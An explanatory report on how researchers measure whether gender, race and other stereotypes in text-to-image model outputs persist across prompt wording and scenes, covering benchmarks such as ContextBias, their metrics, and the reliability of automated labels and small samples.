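# Robustness of Social Bias in Text-to-Image Generation Across Prompts and Scenes

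## What does it mean for a stereotype in generated images to be robust?

Text-to-image models turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Much of the picture's content comes from the model rather than the prompt. A request for "a photo of a nurse" tends to produce a woman, and a request for a scientist tends to produce someone in a white coat, though neither prompt specifies these details. Such a stereotype is robust if it persists when the rest of the prompt changes, for example when someone rewords it, places the nurse in a supermarket, or asks for a crowded street instead of a portrait.

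### From a prompt and a seed to a picture

Generation begins with a text encoder, a neural network that converts the prompt into long lists of numbers that guide the rest of the process. In a diffusion model, a second network starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of a few dozen steps. A decoder then expands the compressed result into a full-size image. Autoregressive models, the other large family, build an image from small coded pieces, predicting them one after another much as a language model predicts words. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* that if the text encoder links "doctor" mainly with men, the later stages work from a skewed instruction.

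The seed is the number that fixes the starting noise. A new seed with the same prompt gives a new picture, often a very different one. According to *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), the starting noise strongly affects colours, poses and layout whatever the prompt is about.

The same prompt and seed often produce different images, although in principle they should return the same one every time. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) held both fixed on six models and found that the output still depended on the type of graphics processor and on the other images in the same batch. With Emu3.5, an autoregressive model, none of 100 images generated in a batch matched its counterpart generated alone. Most of the altered images were just as good.

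One picture of a female nurse is weak evidence of bias, because a model with no gender skew would produce a woman about half the time. Such a model would produce ten women in a row about once in a thousand attempts, and a hundred in a row practically never. Bias is a property of a set of images, so an auditor keeps the prompt fixed, varies the seed and measures the share of images that show some feature, which is the feature's prevalence. For a feature that appears in 95 of 100 images, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way.

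The role is the occupation or social position in the prompt, such as "nurse". A cue is a visible feature linked to the role, such as scrubs or apparent gender. A label is the word that an annotator or a second model assigns to the cue. A stereotype is narrower than a cue. It is a generalisation about a group of people that recurs in the images although the prompt doesn't specify it, such as that nurses are women or that thieves have dark skin.

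The people in generated images do not exist, so they have no inherent gender or ethnicity, as *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues) notes. "Apparent gender" therefore means how they look to a viewer. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers and found that "gender" in all of them amounts to perceived presentation. Only six of the papers looked beyond men and women.

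### Wording, scene and composition

Rewording changes a prompt's phrasing but keeps the request the same, as when "a photo of a nurse" becomes "a photograph showing a nurse". It is easy to change the request by accident. "A photo of a beautiful nurse" adds a qualifier with its own associations, and a shift in apparent age or gender could come from that word alone.

Changing the location or activity puts the same role in a different scene. The scene can fit the job (a nurse taking blood pressure in a clinic) or be unrelated to it (a nurse choosing apples in a supermarket). The unrelated scene is the harder test because scrubs are expected in a clinic but need another explanation if they appear in a supermarket.

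A change of composition alters how close the camera is, how many people are in the picture, or whether it is a photograph or a comic strip. Some associations can appear only after such a change. For example, a portrait of a doctor alone cannot show whether the model makes the doctor a man and the assistant a woman.

In practice, one of these changes can cause another. Adding "in a park" to a prompt may well produce a wider shot, with a smaller face and the hands and shoes in view. If a cue then disappears, the cause may be the park or the framing.

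In a hypothetical example, a model generates 100 images from the prompt "a photo of a chemist", and 95 show a white coat. It then generates another 100 from a prompt that puts the chemist in a park, feeding ducks.

Suppose 94 of the park images show the coat. The range, the gap between the highest and lowest prevalence, is then one point, which is well within chance. The word "chemist" is apparently enough to produce the coat, even in a park. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for this sort of comparison, classes a label as stable only if its range is under five points and a statistical test finds no significant difference between the conditions.

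Suppose instead that 60 show the coat. A drop of 35 points is far too large to be due to chance. The coat still appears more often than not, but anyone who had looked only at the portraits would have overestimated how consistently it appears. An average of 60% can also hide differences between activities. For example, nearly every chemist standing by the pond might wear a coat while hardly any kneeling there do, so the next step would be to break the figure down by activity.

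If only 10% of the chemists generated in a park wear white coats, the coat in the plain portraits looks like part of a laboratory scene that the prompt didn't ask for. The plain prompt doesn't specify a background, so the model adds benches and flasks, and the coat with them. The claim "This model puts chemists in white coats" would then be true of plain portraits but not of chemists in a park.

If the attribute is "looks like a man" instead of a coat, 94% means the same thing as before, and 60% is fairly close to an even split. But 10% no longer means that the cue has gone away, because almost every visible person receives some gender label, whereas a coat can be absent. If the other 90 chemists look like women, the park has reversed the skew.

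A cue can also be persistent without appearing in most images. One that appears in 30% of both portraits and park scenes is as persistent as one that appears in 95% of both.

### Biased compared with what?

To call a distribution biased, one needs a reference. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) writes the idea as a subtraction:

B(C) = P_gen(C) − P_ideal(C)

Here P_gen(C) is the share of generated images with attribute C, and P_ideal(C) is the share with that attribute in the reference distribution. The hard part of calculating the difference between them is choosing P_ideal.

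Gender bias in images of a job can be measured against equal shares of women and men or against labour statistics. The choice of baseline can change even the direction of the measured bias. Luccioni and colleagues sorted professions into fifths by the share of women in the US workforce. In the top fifth, women make up 86.8% of workers on average, and 83.0% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell into visual clusters associated with the word "woman". If one treats those clusters as a rough count of women, the model overrepresents women by 33 points against equal shares and underrepresents them by about 4 points against the workforce.

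The country that the reference data come from also matters. *BAFIS* (2026), an audit of more recent models, used German employment figures and did not find the exaggeration that earlier work had reported relative to American figures. The difference may come partly from the models and partly from the reference. *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025) better isolates the effect of the reference. For the prompt "computer programmer", it replaced a uniform reference with one estimated from 48 pictures on Google Images. This could significantly change its scores for how strongly one bias depends on another.

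Neither labour statistics nor equal shares in every job are a neutral target. Naik and Nushi (2023) warn in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* that a model that matches labour statistics is not necessarily fair, because the real workforce is also skewed. *FairT2I* (2025) attributes part of that skew to unequal access to education and discrimination at work. Equal shares in every job, meanwhile, don't match any real workforce. Whichever target auditors choose, they usually report only the distance from it. Smith and colleagues found few studies that set an acceptable gap in advance.

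A researcher can also compare the model's output for one prompt with its output for another, without an outside reference, such as "nurse" with "woman" or "nurse" with "nurse in a supermarket". Tests of persistence do this. The method avoids the argument over the right target but doesn't settle it, because a model that makes half its nurses men in every scene and a model that makes none of them men are both perfectly persistent.

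### A persistent cue need not be a harmful one

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists welding helmets and heat-resistant gloves among the equipment that protects welders from injury, so a model that puts gloves on its welders reproduces something true about the job. If the welders still wear gloves in a supermarket, the image is a little silly but harmless. Being a man, unlike wearing gloves, is not part of welding, even though most welders are men. When every welder in every scene looks like a man, the images present welding as men's work.

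A persistence score cannot separate these cases, since gloves and apparent gender can produce identical scores. Kolli and colleagues make the same point about their own measure of concentration, which may pick up a real visual regularity of an occupation as easily as an unwanted stereotype. Telling the two apart takes a normative judgement. White coats on scientists fall somewhere in between. The coat alone is at worst a cliché, but it becomes more troubling if the men in the pictures get coats and the women get clipboards, because the coat then marks rank.

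The argument that stereotyped images cause harm depends on how they affect viewers. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which images changed people's beliefs about how common a group is in the real world. This effect applies to the apparent gender or race of people shown in an occupation, but hardly to details such as gloves.

A harmful association also doesn't have to be persistent. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, prompted OpenAI's DALL·E with "a disabled woman leading a meeting". In the images, the visibly disabled person appeared to be listening to someone else in authority. The problem went away when they replaced "disabled" with "blonde". This is a striking example and not a measured rate, but portraits of one person could not have revealed it.

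### The audits of 2023

Three conference papers from 2023 established that image models have an occupational bias. Their figures come from systems that are now several generations old.

In a preprint from late 2022, Bianchi and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by one of ten occupations, and generated 100 images for each. They labeled the gender and race of each face using CLIP, a network that represents images and text in a common space. To do this, they averaged CLIP's representations of photographs of people who had stated their own gender and race, for each group, and assigned each generated face to the nearest average. This method labeled every image of a nurse, housekeeper or flight attendant as female. It labeled 99% of the software developers as white, compared with 56% of software developers in the US workforce. Because CLIP is a component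 of Stable Diffusion, these labels are not an independent check on what a human viewer would see.

Naik and Nushi had three crowdworkers label each image and kept a label if at least two agreed. They sampled 50 images per occupation from each of two models, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1. The share of women in the images was within five percentage points of US labour statistics for only 8 of 43 occupations with DALL·E 2, and for 7 with Stable Diffusion. Yet across occupations, the models' shares correlated with the labour figures at 0.84 and 0.87 respectively. The models therefore mostly ranked occupations correctly by their share of women but got the proportions wrong, often by exaggerating the imbalance. For example, DALL·E 2 produced almost no female chief executives, and Stable Diffusion produced almost no male nurses.

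Luccioni and colleagues tested the widest range, with 146 professions and three systems. They generated images from 68 prompts that combined terms for ethnicity and gender, sorted those images into 24 clusters by visual similarity, and checked which clusters the profession images fell into. This let them avoid assigning a gender to anyone pictured. A single cluster, made up largely of images from prompts for white men, contained 40.1% of the profession images. The middle fifth of professions is the most informative, because women hold 47.1% of those jobs. Clusters associated with "woman" received 32.2% of the images there from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 23.1% from Stable Diffusion 2 and 6.0% from DALL·E 2.

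All three teams used prompts that make faces prominent. Luccioni and colleagues tried several openings and kept "Photo portrait of" because it gave the most realistic results. Naik and Nushi chose wording that would produce clear, prominent faces, and they dropped prompts when objects or surroundings replaced or hid the person. For example, "a garbage collector" mostly produced containers, and photographers had cameras in front of their faces. This approach was sensible for counting apparent gender, but it meant that the audits mostly looked at people who weren't doing anything or in any particular setting.

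Some of the occupational prompts were longer, but the added words described the person, as in "a female doctor" or "from diverse cultures", and not the place or activity. Later work kept much the same focus. Of the 32 studies of gender bias that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 dealt with occupations, and the studies usually relied on hand-written lists of test prompts. The 2023 figures are good evidence about images generated from "a photo of a nurse", but almost none about images of a nurse in a supermarket.

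## How do researchers test whether a stereotype survives a change of scene?

The 2023 audits measured people in portraits. To find out whether a cue persists in another scene, such as a supermarket, researchers have to keep the role the same, change the scene and record the same features each time. Kolli and colleagues designed ContextBias to do this for 92 occupations from the US government's Standard Occupational Classification.

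### From a job title to 180 pictures

For a flight attendant, the context-free prompt is "a photo of a flight attendant". Related prompts add a place that suits the job, with or without an activity. Unrelated prompts have the same sentence structure but use an everyday place, such as a laundromat or a dog park. Kitchens and parks appear on both the related and unrelated lists because a kitchen, for example, is related to a cook but not to a judge.

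The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to generate candidate places and activities. They then removed by hand any that were rare, implausible or likely to introduce other stereotypes, along with places whose meaning depends on the customs of a particular culture. This filtering makes it easier to attribute a change in the images to the mismatch between role and place, but ContextBias therefore cannot show what happens in culturally loaded scenes, such as a religious festival.

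Each role has five base prompts: one plain, two related and two unrelated. Two paraphrases of each add ten more, and another three prompts swap in a different place or activity of the same kind. That makes 18 prompts per role and 1,656 in total. The researchers ran every prompt with ten seeds on each of four generators (FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image), producing 180 images per role on each generator and 66,240 overall. They kept each generator's settings constant except for the seed.

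An unrelated prompt differs from a plain one in two ways, since it adds a scene and the scene doesn't fit the job. Comparing related and unrelated prompts is cleaner because both contain a scene and only its fit with the job changes.

### From a picture to a set of labels

GPT-5-mini, a vision-language model (one that can describe an image or answer questions about it), fills in the same 30-entry form for every image. Twenty-one entries concern the people, including apparent gender, age range, skin tone, hair, clothing and pose. Five cover the look of the scene, such as its mood and weather, three cover the camera, and the last lists the most prominent objects. One of the entries for people is only an identifier, such as "p1", so 29 of the 30 describe something visible.

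Most entries have a fixed list of answers, such as light, medium or dark for skin tone. The model names objects, garments and activities in free text, and it writes "unknown" when it cannot determine the answer. The researchers leave the unknowns out of their calculations. Their instructions allow the model to give "non-binary" as an apparent gender, but their analysis uses only the labels "female", "male" and "unknown".

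The record for a flight attendant in a laundromat might list female, young adult, smiling, standing, jacket, scarf, laundry basket and medium framing. The researchers group free descriptions with similar meanings and have GPT-4o-mini reduce each group to its core concept, so that "lab coat" and "white medical coat" both count as "coat". In a check on 1,200 images, the automatic labels matched the consensus of three human annotators about 83% of the time.

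The researchers then tally the labels for each role, condition and generator to get a distribution for each attribute, such as 99% female and 1% male. They calculate two scores from these distributions, one for how concentrated the labels are and one for whether a particular label persists.

### How concentrated are the labels?

The score for concentration is called Bias Intensity:

BI = 1 − H(p) / log|Y|

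Here p is the distribution of labels, |Y| is the number of possible labels, and H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) is the Shannon entropy, which increases as the labels become more evenly spread. BI is 0 when the labels are spread evenly and 1 when every image has the same label.

For a role with 90% men and 10% women, the entropy is −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1), or about 0.325. The maximum for two labels is ln 2, about 0.693, so BI is 1 − 0.325/0.693, or about 0.53. The scale is far from linear, since a 75/25 split scores 0.19 and a 60/40 split only 0.03.

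BI does not depend on which label is most common. If a model drew 90% men in portraits and 90% women in the park, BI would be 0.53 in both cases, even though the stereotype had reversed.

The score also depends on the number of possible labels. An even split between men and women scores 0, but an even split between black and brown hair scores 0.70 if there are ten possible hair colours. Comparing the BI of gender with that of hair colour is therefore risky. Comparing the same attribute across scenes avoids this problem.

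### Why pooling roles can reverse the result

Kolli and colleagues calculate BI both by pooling the images of all roles and scoring the combined distribution, and by scoring each role separately and averaging the scores. The two results can move in opposite directions.

Suppose a model generates equal numbers of images of mechanics and nurses. In plain portraits, every mechanic is a man and every nurse is a woman. In unrelated scenes, the mechanics are still all men, but half of the nurses are men.

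| | Plain portraits | Unrelated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics who look like men | 100% | 100% |
| Nurses who look like men | 0% | 50% |
| Both roles pooled | 50% | 75% |
| BI, pooled | 0 | 0.19 |
| BI, average of the two roles | 1 | 0.5 |

The pooled score rises because the images contain more men overall. The average per role falls because the word "nurse" no longer determines the person's gender. The average per role is more relevant to whether an occupational stereotype survives, while the pooled score can show whether different roles are becoming more alike.

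The actual results diverge in the same way. Across all attributes and generators, pooled BI rose from 0.452 for plain prompts to 0.499 for unrelated ones, while average per-role BI fell from 0.724 to 0.694. In the body of the paper, Kolli and colleagues conclude that unrelated scenes pull different roles towards a shared default without making any one role more uniform. They reject the reading that unrelated scenes strengthen stereotypes, which a reader could easily take from the abstract because it gives only the pooled rise.

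Related scenes instead lowered the pooled score by 0.027 compared with plain prompts. The score therefore rises more, by 0.072, between related and unrelated scenes, which is the cleaner comparison.

As expected, the average BI per role is higher than the pooled score in both conditions. Mixing distributions in equal parts never gives a lower entropy than their average, so pooling can only reduce BI or leave it unchanged, and only the direction of change is informative.

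Small samples also inflate BI. If a role's images are half men and half women overall, two chosen at random will show the same gender half the time, so the average BI from two images is 0.5 instead of 0. Plain prompts yield the fewest images, which would make portraits look more concentrated than they are. To prevent this, the researchers repeatedly drew samples of equal size from each condition and averaged the results. BI also fell when they applied a standard statistical correction to all the images.

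### Is the same label still there?

Because BI cannot show which label dominates, ContextBias has a second measure for individual labels, the Context Consistency Score:

CCS = prevalence / (1 + range)

Prevalence here is the label's percentage across all three conditions combined, and the range is in percentage points. The researchers calculate the score for each generator and then average the four results. For flight attendants who look like women, the published figures give:

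| Generator | Prevalence | Range (points) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 99% | 5.0 | 16.5 |
| FLUX.1 | 99% | 5.0 | 16.5 |
| Qwen-Image | 99% | 1.7 | 36.7 |

The average is about 42, and the published score is 42.6 because the researchers used unrounded numbers. All four generators almost always draw a woman, yet their scores run from 16.5 to 100. Stable Diffusion XL contributes more than half of the total. Averaging the prevalences and ranges before applying the formula would give a score of only about 25.

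The formula can also rank cues in a strange order. In Qwen-Image's pictures of pharmacists, a coat has a prevalence of 50% and a range of zero, so it scores 50. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures of flight attendants, the label "female" has a prevalence of 99% but scores only a third as much, because its range is five points and no label with that range can score above 16.7.

This ranking depends on the units. If both quantities were fractions instead of percentages, the flight attendant would score 0.99/1.05, or 0.94, and the coat 0.50, even though the images would be the same. Reading the prevalence and the range separately is therefore safer than ranking cues by CCS.

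The 50% figure for pharmacists' coats also needs some caution. Kolli and colleagues define prevalence as a share of images, but they also report 50% for shirts on Qwen-Image's farmers, entrepreneurs and supervisors. The repeated figure would be easy to explain if the percentages were shares of all recorded garments and each person wore about two. In that case, nearly every pharmacist may have a coat.

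CCS is also undefined for a label that is missing from any of the three conditions, so a cue that disappears completely in unrelated scenes gets no score rather than a low one.

The rule for calling a label stable, or "invariant", is separate from CCS. The label's range must be within the limit, which the methods section sets at below five points, though the results allow exactly five. A chi-squared test, which compares the label's counts in the three conditions with those expected if its prevalence were the same in all of them, must also give a p-value above 0.05.

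The difference matters for the flight attendant, where the range is exactly 5.0 and the p-value is 0.06 in both Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. The paper counts the label as invariant in all four generators, but under the stricter wording it would be invariant in only two. Passing the test is also fairly weak evidence of stability, since a small sample can easily miss a real difference.

### Letting a model propose the biases

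A fixed form makes scenes comparable, but it can only record features that it has an entry for. When Bianchi and colleagues generated images of "a disabled woman leading a meeting", someone else appeared to be in charge. ContextBias might record a wheelchair and a seated pose, but its form has no entry for who is leading. Open-ended methods instead use a language model to suggest what to look for.

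*OpenBias* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2024) starts from captions of real photographs. For each caption, the language model Llama lists possible biases, each with a question to ask about the image and a set of possible answers. For "A picture of a doctor", one is gender, with the question "What is the gender of the doctor?" and the answers "male" and "female". Llama also labels whether the caption already contains the answer. The researchers merge overlapping biases and discard any with fewer than 30 captions. They then generate images from the captions and use a vision-language model to answer the questions.

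This turned up biases that few people would have thought to test. For example, three versions of Stable Diffusion drew mostly double beds and more boys than girls. Other proposed biases involved laptop brands, horse breeds and the size of waves. ContextBias lists objects, so it would record a laptop but not its brand.

Measuring the size of a bias is harder than finding it, and studies can disagree. D'Incà and colleagues compared gender scores from their method, OpenBias, with scores that Gandikota and colleagues had published for 36 occupations. On the scale they used, 0 is an even split and 1 means that everyone has the same gender. Both methods gave housekeepers 0.93, but OpenBias scored doctors at 0.23 and cooks at 0.00, while Gandikota and colleagues had reported 0.78 and 0.82. The average difference was 0.20.

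Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023), in *TIBET*, tailor the search for bias to a single prompt. They use GPT-3 to list dimensions along which the images might be biased and to write counterfactual prompts, each of which changes the original along one dimension. For "a philosopher", a counterfactual might specify a Native American philosopher. They generate 48 images for each prompt and use a vision-language model to extract concepts such as "man" or "serious" from them.

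They then measure how much the two sets of images overlap. They add up the smaller of each concept's two frequencies and divide by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose "man" appears 40 times in the original set and 10 times in the counterfactual one, while "serious" appears 30 times in both. The overlap is (10 + 30)/(40 + 30), or about 0.57. If the original images overlap much more with one counterfactual than with the others, they count this as a bias. For instance, Stable Diffusion 2.1 mostly depicted philosophers as Greek.

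Chinchure and colleagues checked GPT-3's suggestions by asking crowdworkers which dimensions could be biased for each of 100 prompts. The workers agreed with 90% of GPT-3's suggestions, but GPT-3 had suggested only 54% of the dimensions that the workers selected. For common social biases such as gender and age, it had suggested 87%. Open-ended discovery is therefore more likely to miss unfamiliar biases, which are the main reason to use it.

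*TIBET* also gives an example of place affecting gender. Pharmacists were more often men when the prompt placed them in Asia or Africa than when it named no place, and less often men when it placed them in Europe. ContextBias could not have detected this because it uses generic places such as parks and supermarkets.

Open-ended methods are also limited by the captions they start from. *MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) argues that OpenBias can find only the biases its captions raise. *AutoDebias* (2025) reports that OpenBias correctly detected only 31.1% of biases on the AutoDebias benchmark, compared with 91.6% for its own method, and that OpenBias was not designed for details such as spiky hair. The size of the gap deserves some scepticism because the developers of AutoDebias were testing a rival method.

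Cohen and colleagues search automatically for prompts that produce biased images. A language model writes a batch of prompts, and the researchers score each prompt by how poorly its images cover its plausible readings. The language model then writes variations on the worst prompts, and the cycle repeats. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) also doesn't use a list of prompts written by people.

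When Cohen and colleagues applied their score to "a photo of a nurse", all three models they tested generated mostly women. Most of the Stable Diffusion 2.1 images were also black and white, and FLUX.1 Schnell often showed the nurses in masks. But their search would not reveal whether the masks persist when the nurse is in a supermarket, because its variations can replace the role, for example turning "a doctor" into "a dentist". OpenBias has a similar limitation because its captions place people in many scenes, such as a traffic officer leaning on a sign, but don't systematically place the same officer somewhere else. An auditor could use an open-ended method to discover the masks, then test whether they persist across scenes with a controlled set of prompts like that of ContextBias.

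## How far can the labels, samples and tests be trusted?

Suppose such a test finds masks on 95% of the nurses in portraits and 93% of those in supermarkets. Before calling the mask persistent, an auditor needs to know how often the labelling model gets masks wrong, how much the two percentages would vary with new seeds, and whether the statistical test could have detected a real change.

### Prompts that state the answer

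Kolli and colleagues checked GPT-5-mini's labels on images whose prompts name an attribute, such as "a photo of a male bartender". They wrote 220 of these prompts, generated ten images from each on all four generators, and counted how often the label matched the prompt. Overall accuracy ran from 86.4% on FLUX.1 to 92.1% on Stable Diffusion XL, but it varied much more by attribute:

| Attribute | Lowest accuracy on any generator | Highest |
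|---|---|---|
| Apparent gender | 99.3% | 100% |
| Garments | 84.8% | 87.7% |
| Objects | 76.1% | 85.5% |
| Age range | 65% | 100% |
| Whether the person wears glasses or goggles | 60% | 95.5% |
| Framing | 58% | 68% |
| Skin tone | 50% | 100% |

These accuracy figures partly reflect how well the generators followed their prompts. The same model labelled every image, yet its accuracy on skin tone was 50% for FLUX.1 images and 100% for Qwen-Image images. FLUX.1 may have failed to produce the requested skin tone half the time, in which case many of the labels counted as wrong were right. Accuracy on framing was low for all four generators, which suggests that the problem there lies more with the labels. The framing options include "medium" and "balanced", and one picture can easily be both.

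The test is also easy. A generator asked for a male bartender will usually draw someone who is plainly a man, whereas a bartender in a dog park may be small, blurred or facing away. The researchers took the 220 attributes from labels that already dominated each role, so the prompts include "a photo of a female flight attendant". A labelling model that ignored faces and called every flight attendant a woman would label that image correctly, so male flight attendants would be a better check.

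*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) comes closer to this. It uses prompts such as "a group of three Black women" for every combination of four races and two genders. On 1,832 faces, CLIP and the face classifier FairFace were each right about gender more than 99% of the time and about race 95–96% of the time. But these prompts still name the race and gender, and the researchers kept only images in which a face detector found the right number of faces.

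Comparison with human labels on ordinary test images is harder. Kolli and colleagues report 83% agreement between GPT-5-mini and the consensus of three annotators, which corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators judged sets of ten images, naming the most common label in each set and estimating how many images it fitted. Agreement on the most common label is weak evidence of accuracy on individual images. If nine of ten mechanics look like men, the labelling model could mislabel three of them and still name the right majority.

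Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but the unrounded figures, 0.826 for agreement and 0.822 for kappa, imply that chance would produce agreement only about 2% of the time. Chance agreement is far more common on a question with two possible answers. The calculation presumably pooled all 23 questions, including open-ended ones, so it doesn't measure how well the model labels gender or skin tone in particular.

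Other studies suggest that apparent gender is easier to label than race or age. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), four annotators labelled images of people in five occupations and reached a kappa of 0.82 for gender and 0.74 for race. *BiasIG* (2026) compared five off-the-shelf models with human labels on 1,000 generated images. The models' accuracy was 87–100% for sex, 71–89% for race and 32–82% for age. Further training on 195,028 labelled images raised one model's accuracy on age to 95%.

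Skin tone can also be measured directly from an image's pixels. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, computed it in CIELAB, a colour system that separates lightness from hue, and also classified race. The two measures can give different pictures of the same model. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo diverged most from US census data on race overall but produced the widest range of skin tones. Pixel values are a weak measure for comparing scenes, since the same skin would have different values in a sunny park and a dim garage.

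Random labelling errors make cues look more stable than they are. If there are two possible labels and the labelling model picks the wrong one 25% of the time in every scene, a real change of 10 percentage points shows up as 5. The effect is negligible for gender, where accuracy is 99%. It could hide a substantial change in framing or, on three of the generators, in skin tone, where the table shows lower accuracy.

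### Labels that leak from the clothes or the background

Labelling errors that depend on the scene can distort results more than random ones. Suppose a model generates 100 portraits of mechanics, and 90 look like men. It then generates 100 mechanics in a park. Only 60 show their faces, and 36 of those (60%) look like men. The other 40 are bent over with their faces hidden. If the labelling model labels all 40 as men because they wear overalls, the measured share of men in the park rises to 76%, and the drop from portraits to the park shrinks from 30 points to 14.

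Leakage from the background into the labels can have the opposite effect, making a stable cue seem to depend on the scene. If the labelling model treats a garage as evidence of a man and a kitchen as evidence of a woman, moving the mechanic from a garage to a kitchen could change the label even though the person looks the same.

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, show that models do guess in this way when they have to choose an answer. They generated more than 800 images of workers whose gender isn't visible, had a person check every one, and asked four vision-language models to guess "male" or "female". All four labelled every firefighter male. They also labelled 88–97% of the hairdressers male, but only 33–58% of the nurses. The models therefore lean towards "male" in general, but how far they lean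 also depends on the occupation. When one model was prompted to list reasons for labelling a construction worker male, its answer cited the high-visibility jacket and the drill.

The models did much better without the forced choice. When asked only to describe what the person was doing, three of the four almost never mentioned gender, but the fourth, LLaVA, called 80% of the delivery drivers men. Kolli and colleagues allow "unknown" as an answer and tell GPT-5-mini not to infer anything it can't see, so their set-up is closer to the open description than to the forced choice. They accept that GPT-5-mini's own associations with occupations may still affect its labels, but consider this unlikely to explain their results.

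Cropping an image to the person removes much of the background. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used a detector to draw a box around each person, then gave only the contents of the box to a vision-language model, which could answer "female", "male" or "unclear". Its answers matched the human labels on 228 of 229 photographs of single people. But the crop still includes clothing, such as a mechanic's overalls. At least for gender, cropping to the face would remove most of the clothing too.

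Images without a recognisable gender are a problem even if the model correctly labels them as unknown. Girrbach and colleagues discarded 302,829 such images out of 3.2 million. A sample of these mostly showed people who were small, blurred or partly hidden. Discarding them is sensible, but faces may be hidden more often in one scene than in another, or more often for men than for women. The remaining images would then give a distorted comparison, so an auditor should report the share of unknowns for each scene.

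### Seven gender detectors and 6,000 human labels

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, measured how much labelling errors affect an audit's conclusions. They generated 20 images from each of 100 prompts on each of three models, and two annotators labelled all 6,000 images by gender. The annotators could not assign a gender to 12.48% of the images because they showed nobody, several people, or no clear face. The researchers then ran seven automatic detectors on the same images.

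The bias score is the gap between the number of men and women for each prompt, divided by the total and averaged over prompts. An even split scores 0 and a single gender scores 1. According to the human labels, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 was the least biased model, at 0.631. The CLIP-Prob detector put it at 0.801, an overestimate of 27%, and ranked it second.

CLIP-Prob was nevertheless the most accurate of the seven at telling men from women, at 98.2%. But it discards any image where it is less than 90% confident, which removed 81% of the clear images and left an average of only three or four per prompt. Having so few images inflates this score, just as it inflates Bias Intensity. A model with no bias would average 0.18 with 20 images per prompt and 0.38 with four. A detector's accuracy therefore means little without the share of images it discarded.

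The other widely used detectors had milder problems. Plain CLIP doesn't discard any images, so it assigned a gender even to pictures without a person. FairFace, which looks for a face first, removed 72% of the unusable images and kept 98% of the clear ones. All seven detectors were better at recognising men than women, which would exaggerate a male skew and understate a female one.

An accurate overall score can also hide errors in individual roles. The detector MiVOLO came within 3% of the true bias score on all three models. For single prompts, it was off by an average of 0.21 with Dreamlike, on a scale from −1 (all women) to +1 (all men). These errors largely cancelled out across prompts, but they would remain in a claim about a single role, such as nurses.

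Lyu and colleagues then built a detector that requires a face, rejects images with a prominent second person, and crops to the main person before applying CLIP. Its scores were within 0.47–1.23% of the true scores. They designed it after studying the errors on these images, so it may do somewhat worse on new ones.

### Thirty images and a limit of five points

Even perfect labels leave the luck of the seeds. In the benchmark of Kolli and colleagues, three plain prompts with ten seeds each give 30 images per role and generator. For a cue with a true prevalence of 50%, the standard error is

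√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.091,

or about 9 points, and the usual 95% margin is about 18 points either way. Two sets of 30 images from exactly the same process would differ by less than the five-point limit for invariance only about 30% of the time. A cue of middling prevalence can thus be perfectly stable and still fail.

The samples behind the gender results may be even smaller. The published test statistics fit groups of 20, 50 and 60 images for the three conditions. If those sizes are right, one image in the group of 20 changes its percentage by five points. The range of 5.0 for flight attendants in Stable Diffusion 3.5 would then come from a single image, and a second one like it would have pushed the range over the limit.

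Sampling error is smaller for cues that appear in nearly every image, with a standard error under 2 points for 30 images at a prevalence of 99%. But a small group can show a cue in every image by chance. A model that draws women 90% of the time would still produce 20 women in a row about one time in eight. Girrbach and colleagues generated 200 images per prompt, 40 from each of five wordings, which reduces the standard error at a prevalence of 50% to 3.5 points. They dropped any prompt with fewer than 100 usable images.

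In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much results change with the seed. Each of the benchmark's 1,831 scenes has three prompts: a neutral one ("a mover helping with relocation"), one with the stereotypical attribute (a man) and one with the opposite attribute (a woman). A vision-language model scores each image from 0 to 5 for how strongly it shows the stereotype. The neutral image's lean is the difference between its score and the opposite image's score, minus the difference between its score and the stereotypical image's score. If the neutral image scores 4, the stereotypical one 5 and the opposite one 1, the lean is (4 − 1) − (5 − 4) = 2.

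Leans from two different seeds correlated at 0.62. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average over k seeds from this correlation r:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This gives a reliability of 0.83 for three seeds and about 0.91 for six. Reliability here means how consistently the scores rank scenes from less to more stereotyped. Three images are still not a good estimate for any one scene, because a feature can appear in only 0, 1, 2 or 3 of them.

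Random seeds matter most when researchers select prompts for producing biased images. Dai and colleagues chose their scenes from 4,705 candidates because the neutral images leaned towards the stereotype, then generated new images for 300 of the chosen scenes. The average lean fell from 1.73 to 1.20. Of the 259 scenes that had leaned towards the stereotype according to the study's main judge, 66% did so again. Part of the drop occurred because the selection had favoured scenes whose first images leaned that way by chance.

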